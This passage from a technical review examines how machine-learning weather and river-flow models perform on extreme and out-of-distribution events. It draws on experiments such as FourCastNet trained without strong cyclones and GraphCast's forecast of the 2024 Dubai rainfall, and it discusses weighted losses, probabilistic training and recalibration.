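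Suppose one model always predicts no runoff and another uses the correct rule. Both have zero error on every training day. They also have zero error on an outlier set of the wettest days, as long as none of those days exceeds 50 mm of rain. On a day with 80 mm, the first model underpredicts runoff by 30 mm, while the second is exactly right. No choice of score or threshold could have revealed this difference beforehand.

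The kinds can overlap. If the training data cover many valleys and the model receives soil depth as an input, the neighbouring valley may be only a new combination of familiar values. If the model doesn't receive soil depth, the same rainfall leads to a different outcome, as if the relation between rainfall and outcome had changed. Statisticians use "covariate shift" for a change in how often different inputs occur, and "concept shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

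Some designs also limit how far a forecast can go beyond the trained range. A random forest, which averages the outcomes of similar training cases, never predicts more than the largest of them. Hydrologists often forecast river flow with long short-term memory networks, which usually compute the forecast as a constant b plus a weighted sum of hidden values, each between −1 and 1. With weights wᵢ, the forecast can never exceed

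b + Σ |wᵢ|

however much rain falls. This limit may be well above the largest flood in the training data, but those data do not show where it ought to be.

### Why most outlier sets stay within the trained range

In an unchanging climate, few new values exceed every value in a long archive. The 39-year archive described earlier has about 240 independent values for each grid cell, month and hour, if each five-day period counts as one value. A new value therefore has a 1 in 241 chance of exceeding all of them, and only about 8% of test cases above the 95th percentile would lie beyond the local training range. Warming raises this share for hot extremes and lowers it for cold ones.

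A value that breaks a local record may still appear elsewhere in a global model's training data. A temperature of 45 °C would break the record in most of Canada, but it is unremarkable in data that include the Sahara. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) warns that the label "record-breaking" hides the difference between a local record and a value outside the training data. Conversely, *Beyond the record* notes that an atmospheric state can be unlike the training data without breaking any record.

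*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which describes a model that generates artificial storms, points out that both halves of a random split can contain equally extreme storms. To test extrapolation, an evaluator therefore has to control what the training set contains instead of splitting the data at random.

### EarthNet2021 and its four tracks

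*EarthNet2021* (Requena-Mesa, Benson and colleagues, 2021) was an early benchmark that separated several kinds of shift, and it tests vegetation forecasting. It contains about 32,000 series of satellite images of European land, each covering an area 2.56 km across with one image every five days. In the main test, a model receives ten images and predicts the next twenty. It also receives the terrain and the weather that actually occurred during the forecast period, so it has to predict how the land responds to a heat wave but not the heat wave itself.

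The EarthNetScore runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It is the harmonic mean of four measures, which compare the pixel values, the trend and distribution of a vegetation index, and the spatial structure of the images. Requena-Mesa and colleagues compared two neural networks, Channel-U-Net and Arcon, with a baseline they call persistence. This baseline repeats the average of the cloud-free values in the images it receives, whereas the persistence forecast used elsewhere repeats the latest value.

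| Track | Test conditions | Persistence | Channel-U-Net | Arcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Same regions as in training, 100 days ahead | 0.2625 | 0.2902 | 0.2803 |
| New regions | Regions absent from training, 100 days ahead | 0.2587 | 0.2854 | 0.2655 |
| Extreme summer | Northern Germany in 2018, 200 days ahead | 0.1939 | 0.2364 | 0.2215 |
| Seasonal cycle | Regions absent from training, two years ahead | 0.2676 | 0.1955 | 0.1587 |

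Testing on new regions lowered Channel-U-Net's score by less than 2% and Arcon's by about 5%, while testing on the extreme summer lowered them by 19% and 21%, respectively. But the new regions were still in Europe, and Requena-Mesa and colleagues say the change of region may be only slight.

The fall cannot be attributed to the heat alone, because the extreme track also has forecasts twice as long and covers one part of Germany in a later year than the training data for those locations. The persistence baseline, which has no trained parameters, fell by 26%, more than the networks did, so their lead over it grew. Isolating the effect of the heat would require a test on the same places in an ordinary summer, with forecasts of the same length.

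On the seasonal track, persistence clearly beat both networks, which had been built for much shorter forecasts. Channel-U-Net had to use its own predictions as input repeatedly, and Arcon may have broken down because it received more than ten images. This failure has more to do with the length of the task than with the rarity of the conditions.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

A cleaner method is to keep the test cases fixed and remove the extremes from the training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with FourCastNet, a learned global weather model that works in six-hour steps. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the archive contains none.

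The strength of a tropical cyclone is visible in the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Meteorologists rank cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5. Sun and colleagues counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which gave them 20 test storms from 2018 to 2023. They trained five versions of the model on data from 1979 to 2015:

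| Version | Removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| NoTC | Every time with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data |
| Rand | A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones |
| NoWP | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| NoNA | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

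They trained each version five times from different random parameters, 25 models in all, and ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states per storm. Full and Rand forecast the storms' development fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. Since Rand did about as well as Full, having less training data cannot explain NoTC's results.

When forecasts started a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, NoTC predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then much more slowly, with the pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When they started a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, NoTC predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from Full and Rand fell below 970 hPa, while all those from NoTC stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on NoTC would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

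The NoTC data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. Unlike tropical cyclones, which draw their energy from the heat released by condensing vapour, those storms draw it from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds are related differently to the pressure. They did not help the model with tropical cyclones, so a model can fail on an event even when its training data contain similar values of one variable.

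Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfied the balance between pressure and wind that holds in real cyclones. Near the storm's centre, neither Full's nor NoTC's forecasts did. Full still predicted the strength of the storms, so the missing balance is probably not the main reason NoTC failed.

The experiment may be a somewhat harsher test than a real gray swan because, for technical reasons, the researchers also deleted the two time steps before each low-pressure one. As a result, in the remaining data, a cyclone near 988 hPa never fell below that level within the next 12 hours.

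Suppose that storms at 990 hPa reach 988 hPa on average by the next step, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 hPa. Those that stay above 988 hPa average 992 hPa. A model trained only on these would learn that storms at 990 hPa weaken by 2 hPa on average, when they actually strengthen by 2 hPa. NoTC's error may therefore come partly from a biased sample near the cut-off, and not only from a lack of stronger examples. Any archive has the same bias near its strongest recorded storm, but there it affects only a few storms.

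The result also concerns only one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect it to apply to other models that learn in the same way, but say that each kind of extreme needs its own test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. These models learned from archives that include strong cyclones, so this finding doesn't contradict the experiment.

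### Learning from storms elsewhere

NoWP and NoNA each did much better than NoTC on the ocean whose strong storms the researchers had removed from the training data. Both predicted that every tested storm would strengthen, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, NoWP did about as well as Full on 3 of 13 storms. The models apparently learned something from strong cyclones in one ocean that they could use in another, although their inputs indirectly reveal the location.

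NoWP and NoNA still did worse than Full, perhaps because their training data contained fewer strong storms overall. About half of the cyclones removed for NoTC were in the western Pacific, and only about 9% were in the North Atlantic.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* describes a storm generator, StormGen, whose results seem to disagree with those for NoTC. StormGen's developers also withheld the most extreme storms from training, but the model still generated many storms beyond the boundary of the training data, and some approached the longest and most intense of the withheld storms.

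But StormGen has to produce a plausible range of storms, while FourCastNet has to predict how strong a particular storm will become. A generator can produce new extremes by combining a duration and a high rainfall rate that each appear in its training data. Even if the resulting storms are realistic, this does not show that a forecaster trained on the same data would predict one from the conditions that lead to it.

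### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport had 144 mm of rain, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. The wettest station in the country had 259.5 mm in 24 hours.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how AI weather models forecast the storm. They used the average rainfall over a square of 100 by 100 km around the city. In ERA5 it peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum in the models' training data for that area. These are the highest 12-hour amounts that three models forecast:

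| Model | Lead time | Peak rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 5 days | Over 50 mm |
| GraphCast | 8 days | Over 40 mm |
| AIFS | 5 days | Over 50 mm |
| FuXi | 5 days | About 25 mm |
| FuXi | 1 day | 44 mm |

GraphCast underestimated the total rainfall from 15 to 17 April by only about 10%, and AIFS by only about 15%. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the storm was not unusually hard to predict.

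A model could make such a forecast by extrapolation, learning from weaker storms near Dubai and continuing the pattern to stronger ones. It could instead use what Sun and colleagues call translocation, learning from equally strong or stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere. The training data contained many such storms between 20° and 50° north. Near Dubai, the wind and humidity were each high but within their earlier range. Only their combination was new to the area, and it carried far more moisture northward than before.

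To find out which explanation applied, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. The peak rainfall in GraphCast's Dubai forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm, though it should have stayed the same if the model had relied on local storms. The forecast of the large-scale circulation remained good, and the model's global accuracy over 72 test dates in 2024 hardly changed.

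This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on data from elsewhere, but weaker evidence that GraphCast could not extrapolate. Capping the rainfall leaves the strong storms in the training data, so the model learns that very moist air produces at most 30 mm of rain. Of the four kinds of case, this is a changed relation rather than a gap. A stricter test would train the model from scratch without those storms, but Sun and colleagues considered that too expensive.

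They also looked at five of the heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data included a storm with 126 mm, so these amounts were rare but within the trained range. But GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. It did better on a storm that broke Dubai's record by a wide margin than on these five.

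Part of this shortfall comes from choosing the five events by their outcome, which makes even an ideal forecast of the mean look too low. Sun and colleagues attribute it partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large patterns better than small ones. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai suggest that smoothing matters a great deal. FuXi predicted 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead using the same training archive, so a lack of examples alone cannot explain the difference.

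Since the change to the rainfall data did not spoil the circulation forecast, an AI model could predict the circulation and a physics-based model could calculate the rain. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* cites a study by Xu and colleagues that did this for the July 2023 floods in North China. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at its edges, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global forecast supplied them.

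### Forecasts far beyond local records

The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' ability to extrapolate is limited. *Beyond the record* therefore tests whether probabilistic AI models still do well when the threshold lies far beyond the old record. It compares four of them with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases. The margin between the old record and the threshold, k, is measured in standard deviations of each year's highest (or lowest) value for the month.

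For heat two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18% to 34% better than the ensemble's at the record itself and 55% to 62% better at k = 2. At ten days, they were 2% to 10% better at the record and 26% to 46% better at k = 2. Most of the advantage at k = 2 came from cases in which no such heat occurred. ECMWF's ensemble predicted heat that extreme about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so the AI models gained mainly by avoiding false alarms. Their larger advantage at k = 2 is therefore not strong evidence of extrapolation.

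On the 28 observed heat cases beyond k = 2, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had an ordinary CRPS 18% worse than the ensemble's. Scoring only observed extremes this way favours forecasters who exaggerate, and 28 neighbouring cases may come from only a few events, so this result does not settle whether the AI models can forecast heat far outside the local range. The cold results are more convincing. On the observed cold cases beyond k = 2, WeatherNext 2 had about half the ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS (0.38 against 0.74 K), and all four AI models scored better than the ensemble.

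For wind, the results varied by model and lead time. In two-day forecasts, three of the AI models kept an advantage over the ensemble up to k = 2, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, went from 29% worse than the ensemble to 37% worse. In ten-day forecasts, two of those three models had lost their advantage at k = 2.

The results also depend on the choice of reference. The thresholds come from ERA5, which most of these AI models were trained on, so the models may match ERA5's climate better than ECMWF's ensemble does. With HRES's starting states as the truth, three of the four models generally did worse than the ensemble at the heat record itself but mostly improved as the threshold rose.

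Wessel and colleagues measured the share of heat records that exceeded every member of an ensemble forecast. It was 39% to 45% for ECMWF's ensemble, depending on the lead time, and 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's share to between 9% and 16%. The original gap therefore reflects biases and narrow spread in ECMWF's ensemble at least as much as any ability of WeatherNext 2 to extrapolate.

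### Three extreme events in detail

*Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with HRES on three events. The first is the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, when the temperature reached 49.6 °C and broke Canada's national record by 4.6 °C. The paper compares each model's RMSE over the region at the heat wave's peak with its RMSE in the calmer summer of 2022.

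At lead times of more than a week, the learned models' RMSE rose to at least three times its 2022 level, while HRES's at most doubled. HRES has no training range in the same sense, so the rise in its error suggests that the event was hard to predict. The greater rise in the learned models' RMSE may come from extrapolation, but forecasting the mean would also contribute. In the earlier example, where half the variance is predictable, an outcome three standard deviations above normal raises the RMSE of an ideal mean forecast to 2.2 times its usual value. For a single run of a perfect physics-based model, the factor is only 1.7.

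This effect doesn't explain why HRES also had a lower absolute error than the learned models up to 6.5 days ahead, although the learned models were better in the calm summer. Pasche and colleagues suggest extrapolation as a possible cause. But the reference data differed, and no model was clearly the best in the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland.

In the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021, by contrast, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecast the wind chill (how cold it feels) at College Station much better than HRES did. FourCastNet had the largest errors, sometimes over 40 °C at long lead times. The physics-based model is therefore not always more accurate for extreme events, and learned models trained on the same archive can differ greatly.

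In the third event, a humid heat wave in South Asia in April 2023, the danger to health depended on humidity near the ground, which none of the three learned models predicted. Pasche and colleagues substituted the humidity at a pressure level close to the surface and left out FourCastNet, which didn't predict that either. The other two learned models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh by more than HRES did.

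Pasche and colleagues caution that three case studies are only anecdotal evidence and that the choice of events may be biased. A disaster may have had a large impact partly because the operational forecast was poor, and choosing such disasters would make HRES look worse than it is.

### Warmer and colder climates

Testing a model in another climate can change its inputs everywhere at once. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) ran such a test on the storm that brought extreme rain to Oroville Dam in California in 2017. The study used MPAS-A, a physics-based model, to simulate the storm in the present climate, a warmer future climate and a cooler pre-industrial one. It then checked whether AI models reproduced the differences between these simulations.

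In the warmer climate, the network design behind FourCastNet and a later relative of it lost almost all of the difference from the present within 24 hours. In the cooler climate, a more moderate change, the AI models also showed a weaker difference than MPAS-A, especially over land. NoTC similarly moved back towards the pressures in its training data when it started from a strong cyclone. However, the MPAS-A reference is itself a simulation, and one storm is not enough to establish how the models would do in general.

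Sun and colleagues cite more favourable evidence from Rackow and colleagues, who found that AI weather models kept relatively robust skill in short forecasts under climate change. Both findings can be true, because a model can lose a climate signal and still have good overall skill. Suppose a model's five-day temperature forecasts have an MSE of 9 °C² and no bias. If the model then loses all of a 2 °C warming, its MSE rises to 9 + 2² = 13 °C², but its RMSE rises only from 3.0 to 3.6 °C, so the forecasts may still be useful.

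Short forecasts also have an advantage over long simulations because their starting state already contains the warming, and the model only has to preserve it for a few days. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) distinguishes forecasting rare weather from predicting how the climate responds to causes absent from the archive, such as higher greenhouse gas concentrations. If a model does not receive those concentrations as an input, their rise can change the relation it learned, even on days when the weather looks ordinary.

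### What a good outlier score predicts

An outlier score is most useful for predicting a model's error if rare cases become more common but otherwise stay the same. If the average error within each group does not change, an evaluator can put the new share of rare cases into the earlier formula that splits the MSE into ordinary and rare cases. For models A and B from the earlier example, with rare-case errors of 9 and 12, raising the share from 1% to 10% gives a total MSE of 1.80 for A and 2.06 for B, so B goes from having the lower MSE to having the higher one. An evaluator could have predicted this reversal from the outlier scores but not from the overall MSE.

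The formula fails when the rare cases become more extreme. NoTC had about the same errors as the full model on global weather and on cyclones of Category 1 and 2. It would therefore have scored well on an outlier set made up of these weaker storms, and the test would not have revealed that it fails on Category 5. The local training range is also an unreliable guide to what a model can forecast, since GraphCast's forecast for Dubai was about one and a half times the previous maximum there.

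A more informative question for a global model is whether the training data contain similar events of comparable strength anywhere. This is hard to measure because an atmospheric state has many variables, and both the cyclone and the Dubai experiments show that their combination matters more than any single value.

If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, even a large set of outliers from before the change cannot show how well the model will do after it. In the invented valley, a model with the correct rule would have had a perfect score on every kind of rain before the building work. Afterwards it would be wrong by 20 mm on a day with only 30 mm of rain, too little to count as extreme under any rainfall threshold.

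## Does giving rare events more weight in training help?

Giving rare events more weight in training usually lowers a model's errors on them and raises its errors on ordinary cases. Part of the gain comes from exaggerated forecasts, because a weighted squared error is lowest for forecasts above the true mean. There is little evidence that weighting helps a model predict which days will be extreme. Training a model to produce a range of possible outcomes avoids this exaggeration, but such models still have difficulty with the tail. Recalibrating a finished model's forecasts takes less computation and can sometimes give similar results.

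### How weights move the best forecast

Suppose developers multiply each squared error in the loss by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is then a weighted mean of the possible outcomes:

x = E[w(Y) · Y] / E[w(Y)]

In the river example, the level will be 5 m with a probability of 10% and 1 m otherwise. If errors on flood days have a weight of w and all others have a weight of 1, the best forecast is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × w × 5) / (0.9 + 0.1 × w):

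| Weight on flood days | Best forecast | MSE, flood days | MSE, other days | MSE, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | 12.96 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 2.0 m | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 3.0 m | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 800 | 4.96 m | under 0.01 | 15.65 | 14.08 |

In every row, the forecaster's only information is that the chance of a flood is 10%. A weight of 3 still lowers the MSE on flood days by 31%, which would look like progress on an outlier set made up of flood days. This is the same forecaster's dilemma, except that the emphasis on rare events is in the training loss instead of the test.

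Giving floods more weight can also improve forecasts if the model had learned too little about the situations that lead to floods. Measuring the error only on flood days cannot distinguish this improvement from exaggerated forecasts.

### Dividing errors by the density of the outcome

Rudy and Sapsis proposed one of the more radical weightings in 2021. Their output-weighted loss divides each squared error by p(y), the probability density of the outcome:

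L = E[e² / p(y)] = ∫ E[e² | y] dy

The density cancels, so river levels between 4 and 5 m count as much as those between 1 and 2 m, no matter how rare either range is. Rudy and Sapsis estimated the density by fitting a smooth curve to a histogram of the training outcomes. They added 0.00001 to the density so that no weight could exceed 100,000.

How much this weighting changes the best forecast depends on how predictable the outcome is. Take again an outcome Y = S + N, where the signal S and the noise N are normal and each contribute half the variance. Dividing each squared error by the density of Y changes the best forecast from S to S divided by the predictable share of the variance, or S/0.5 = 2S. When the outcome is 2, these forecasts also average 2, so a test on extreme outcomes shows no underestimation. But the outcome averages only 1 when the forecast is 2.

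Doubling the ideal mean forecast S lowers the MSE for cases above the 95th percentile from 1.35 to 1.00 but raises the MSE over all cases from 0.50 to 1.00. The doubled forecast exceeds the 95th percentile 12% of the time. If only 20% of the variance were predictable, the best forecast under this loss would be five times the signal, so the exaggeration should grow as predictability falls with lead time.

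Rudy and Sapsis noticed that the loss led to too many false alarms and added a second term. With x as the forecast, the adjusted loss is

L = E[(1/p(y) + p(y)/p(x)) · e²]

The new term is large when the forecast value is much rarer than the outcome, as in a false alarm. The paper also tests a third loss, based on relative entropy, in which the importance of a case grows exponentially with its outcome.

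They tested the losses on two simulated turbulent flows. In one, neural networks predicted sudden bursts in the rate at which the flow loses energy. In the other, they predicted the drag on a square cylinder from 40 pressure readings on its surface. The researchers trained twenty networks for each loss and lead time, then measured the error on rare outcomes as

MSE(ε) = E[e² | p(y) ≤ ε]

This is an outcome-weighted MSE that selects cases by their density instead of a quantile. All three special losses lowered this error for rare outcomes and raised it for common ones. Networks trained on ordinary MSE predicted extremes too rarely, while those trained on the output-weighted loss predicted them too often. For the energy bursts, this overprediction appeared mainly at longer lead times, consistent with the calculation above.

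Rudy and Sapsis also counted false alarms. When the same threshold defined an extreme in the forecasts and in the outcomes, the special losses gave a better balance of precision and recall. Most of this advantage disappeared when the two thresholds could differ. For the energy bursts, all the losses then performed about equally well, except that the special losses did somewhat better on the rarest events at short lead times. For the cylinder, ordinary MSE was best in nearly every case.

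The networks trained on MSE had therefore largely learned which situations lead to an extreme, but their forecasts were too low. Someone who only needed a warning could have lowered the warning threshold instead of retraining the network.

These losses have two further limits for large models. Estimating the density of an outcome with many dimensions, such as a whole weather map, takes far too many samples. Rudy and Sapsis also caution against using these losses for models that take their own predictions as input, because the larger errors on ordinary states would build up from step to step.

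### Moderate weights in weather models

Some recent models use much smaller weights. *MMWSTM-ADRAN+*, the study of temperatures in Baghdad, gives squared errors a weight of 2 if the outcome is above the 95th or below the 5th percentile of its training batch, and 0.5 otherwise. Weighting extremes 4 times as heavily as other outcomes would move the river forecast from 1.4 to 2.2 m. Because the percentiles are computed within each batch, whether a day counts as extreme depends on which other days are in its batch.

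HRRRCast, the regional model for the United States, uses weights that rise smoothly from 1 for common values to at most 3 for rare, intense ones. These weights apply only to hourly rain and radar reflectivity, the strength of the radar echo from rain and hail. According to *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, some systems for forecasting the next few hours use weights of up to 800. HRRRCast's developers first tried a weight that kept growing with intensity, but it produced unrealistically heavy rain and strong echoes.

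In their tests, weights of up to 3 or 5 improved the fractions skill score, especially after the first few hours. This score compares the share of grid points above a threshold in each neighbourhood of the forecast with the share in the observations, so both misses and false alarms lower it. The score improved even for light rain of 0.6 mm an hour, and the developers report no serious harm to forecasts of common events. A maximum weight of 5 was no better than 3 for rain, and it made the distribution of reflectivity less realistic.

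This is better evidence than a lower error on storms alone. But a score at a fixed threshold also penalises a model that consistently forecasts too low, so some of the gain may again come from better calibration. Weighting did not solve the problem of the heaviest rain, since at 11.5 mm an hour the skill of a single forecast from the final 3 km model still fell sharply after the first few lead times.

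A third experiment had the opposite result. In *TailWeather*, Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) present a global dataset of extreme events on land, with an intensity score for each place and day. They left FourCastNet unchanged and trained a small additional network to correct its forecasts, giving more weight to cases with high intensity scores. The correction lowered the RMSE of seven-day wind forecasts by 30% to 55%.

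Detection of extremes still got worse for every hazard, lead time and test year. The measure was the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index, which uses both the hit rate and the false alarm rate and gives a perfect forecast a score of 1. The score fell most for extreme wind one day ahead, by 0.45. Smoothing could explain both the lower RMSE and the worse detection, but Liu and colleagues say their experiment does not establish the mechanism. The experiment compares forecasts with and without the additional network, so it also cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the extra training.

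### Labelling extremes in the input

Developers can also tell a model which parts of its input are extreme. Shrestha, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Extreme Adaptive Transformer for Time Series Forecasting*, did this with Exformer, a model of river flow. Exformer is a transformer, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of its input. It handles the labels in four steps:

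1. A statistical model gives each past time step an outlier score.
2. Time steps with a score above a chosen percentile count as extreme.
3. The model divides the input into short stretches, or patches, and labels each one as normal or extreme from the time steps in it.
4. Extreme patches exchange information only with other extreme patches. Normal patches exchange it only with normal patches that are close by or a fixed interval away.

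The model can compare a current flood with an earlier one in its input without including the many ordinary hours between them. The labels describe the past, so they reveal nothing about the outcome. But if a flood develops from entirely normal conditions, the input has no extreme patches and the mechanism has no effect.

Shrestha and colleagues tested three-day forecasts for four streams in California from September 2021 to May 2022. The table shows the RMSE of Exformer, of the same model with an attention mechanism that ignores the labels, and of PFformer, an earlier model for river flow:

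| Stream | Exformer | Without labels | PFformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.21 |
| Saratoga | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| UpperPen | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| SFC | 15.12 | 15.28 | 14.98 |

The labels lowered the RMSE by about 5% on one stream and by 1% or less on the others. They also lowered the average percentage error on three of the four streams, but this measure gives little weight to a few flood peaks among thousands of ordinary hours.

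Shrestha and colleagues then varied the percentile threshold for extremes from the 50th to the 90th. Errors generally fell as the threshold rose, although on some streams they increased slightly at the highest thresholds, perhaps because too few extreme steps remained to learn from. At the 50th percentile, half of all time steps count as extreme, and even at the 90th, one in ten does, which is not rare.

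All these scores cover the whole test season. Shrestha and colleagues do not report a separate error for floods or a count of false alarms, so there is no direct evidence that the labels improve flood forecasts or that they worsen forecasts of ordinary cases.

### Training on a probabilistic score

Instead of training a model to forecast the mean, developers can add random noise inside it, so that each run produces a different possible outcome, and train it on a score for the whole set of runs. The usual choice is the CRPS. For M forecasts x₁ … x_M and an outcome y, *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) gives it as

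CRPS = (1/M) · Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) · Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between the forecasts, which is zero if they are identical. In the river example, the expected CRPS is 0.72 if every run gives 1.4 m and 0.40 if every run gives 1 m. It is lowest, at 0.36, if a tenth of the runs give 5 m and the others give 1 m. The best set of forecasts therefore includes the flood with the right probability, and the loss counts all days.

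The change adds little computation to each forecast because developers mainly modify the loss and add noise, according to *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025), which describes a probabilistic version of the regional model Bris. An alternative is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from weather maps step by step until it produces a sharp forecast.

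HRRRCast is a diffusion model, and its developers compared its three-hour rain forecasts with those of HREF, an ensemble of physics-based models, over two and a half months. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities over all cases. For more than 25.4 mm of rain, HRRRCast scored better at every shared lead time. For the lightest rain, HREF scored slightly better from 12 to 18 hours ahead. Because HREF is a different kind of model, the comparison does not show how much of the result comes from HRRRCast's probabilistic training.

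The developers also trained a version on the CRPS. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread of the forecasts is about as large as the error of their average. The CRPS version came closer to this than the diffusion model for most variables. Both models had too little spread for rain and reflectivity, the variables with the fattest tails. The developers kept the diffusion model because its storms were sharper and more coherent.

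Probabilistic training can also worsen ordinary forecasts. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a global model trained first on the CRPS and then on rollouts, which are longer forecasts in which the model uses its own predictions as input. After the first stage alone, its error for the 500 hPa geopotential in the tropics was 34% higher than the reference version's at ten days and 146% higher at fifteen. After rollout training, the error was about 3% lower than the reference.

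A model can sometimes produce sharper maps without forecasting probabilities. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new loss made GraphCast's effective resolution about eight times finer, bringing it to 160 km, without changing the network. The added detail allows more realistic peaks but does not show that they are in the right place.

### Weighting the probabilistic score

Developers can also emphasise extremes by training on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which does not reward exaggeration. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that if a model can represent the true distribution and has enough data, every strictly proper score leads to the same forecasts, so emphasising the tail changes nothing. The emphasis matters for real models because they are imperfect, and the score determines where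 their remaining errors fall.

The study tested simple statistical models, neural networks and flexible generative models on wind speeds in the UK. None of them, including the flexible generative models, gave calibrated probabilities for extreme winds. Adding a weighted score or a penalty for tail miscalibration to the loss could improve these probabilities, but it made calibration worse for common winds.

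*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS improved that score for extreme winds but worsened the ordinary CRPS. Both changes were larger with the threshold at the 90th percentile than at the 80th. These scores use all cases, so the improvement cannot come simply from ignoring false alarms.

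Even a well-trained model needs many runs to show a very unlikely outcome. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance appears in at least one of 51 independent runs only about 5% of the time, but in 7,424 runs it appears about seven times on average. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) produced 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023 by running 29 separately trained models from 256 starting states each. The actual outcome fell outside the range of this ensemble less often than it did with smaller ensembles. A larger ensemble gives a more precise estimate of the tail of the model's distribution, but it does not correct errors in that distribution.

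### Recalibrating forecasts after training

Recalibration corrects a model's forecasts without changing the model. The developer collects past forecasts and the outcomes that followed, fits a rule that turns each forecast into a corrected value or a probability distribution, and applies the rule to new forecasts. In the example where half the variance is predictable, doubling the forecasts gives exactly what the output-weighted loss would have produced, and halving the doubled forecasts restores the best estimate of the mean.

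Recalibration is enough when higher forecasts reliably go with higher outcomes and only the values are wrong. The weather models that Biegert and colleagues tested on records differed mainly in miscalibration, so recalibration seems able to correct much of the difference between them. *Towards Fair Comparisons*, by the same group, also found a strong correlation, for every variable, between the potential score of HRES and the actual score of ECMWF's ensemble. This suggests that a recalibrated single forecast can do well in many of the same situations as an ensemble.

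Recalibration also helps to judge a weighted loss. After a developer recalibrates the weighted and unweighted models on the same separate data, their performance can be compared over all cases. If they perform equally well, the weighting only changed the forecast values. If the weighted model is still better, it has probably learned something about extremes.

But recalibration cannot distinguish between situations that get the same forecast. Suppose a model forecasts 1.4 m on two equally common kinds of day, one with a 2% chance of a flood and one with an 18% chance. The best correction based on that forecast gives a 10% chance of a flood on both. Only a model that has learned to tell the two kinds of day apart, perhaps because its loss gave floods more weight, can give a stronger warning on the second.

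Fitting the correction also requires enough past extremes. Isotonic methods like the one Biegert and colleagues used give any forecast above the highest in the fitting data the same distribution as that highest forecast, so they cannot predict an outcome beyond those in the data. Such methods also usually correct each place separately, so they can raise the probability of strong wind at every point but cannot restore the shape of a storm that the model has smoothed away.

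The weather model trained without strong cyclones, whose forecasts levelled off near 980 hPa, is an even harder case. Lowering every forecast near 980 hPa to 950 hPa would make the forecasts for real Category 5 storms look right, but every moderate storm would also be forecast as a Category 5.
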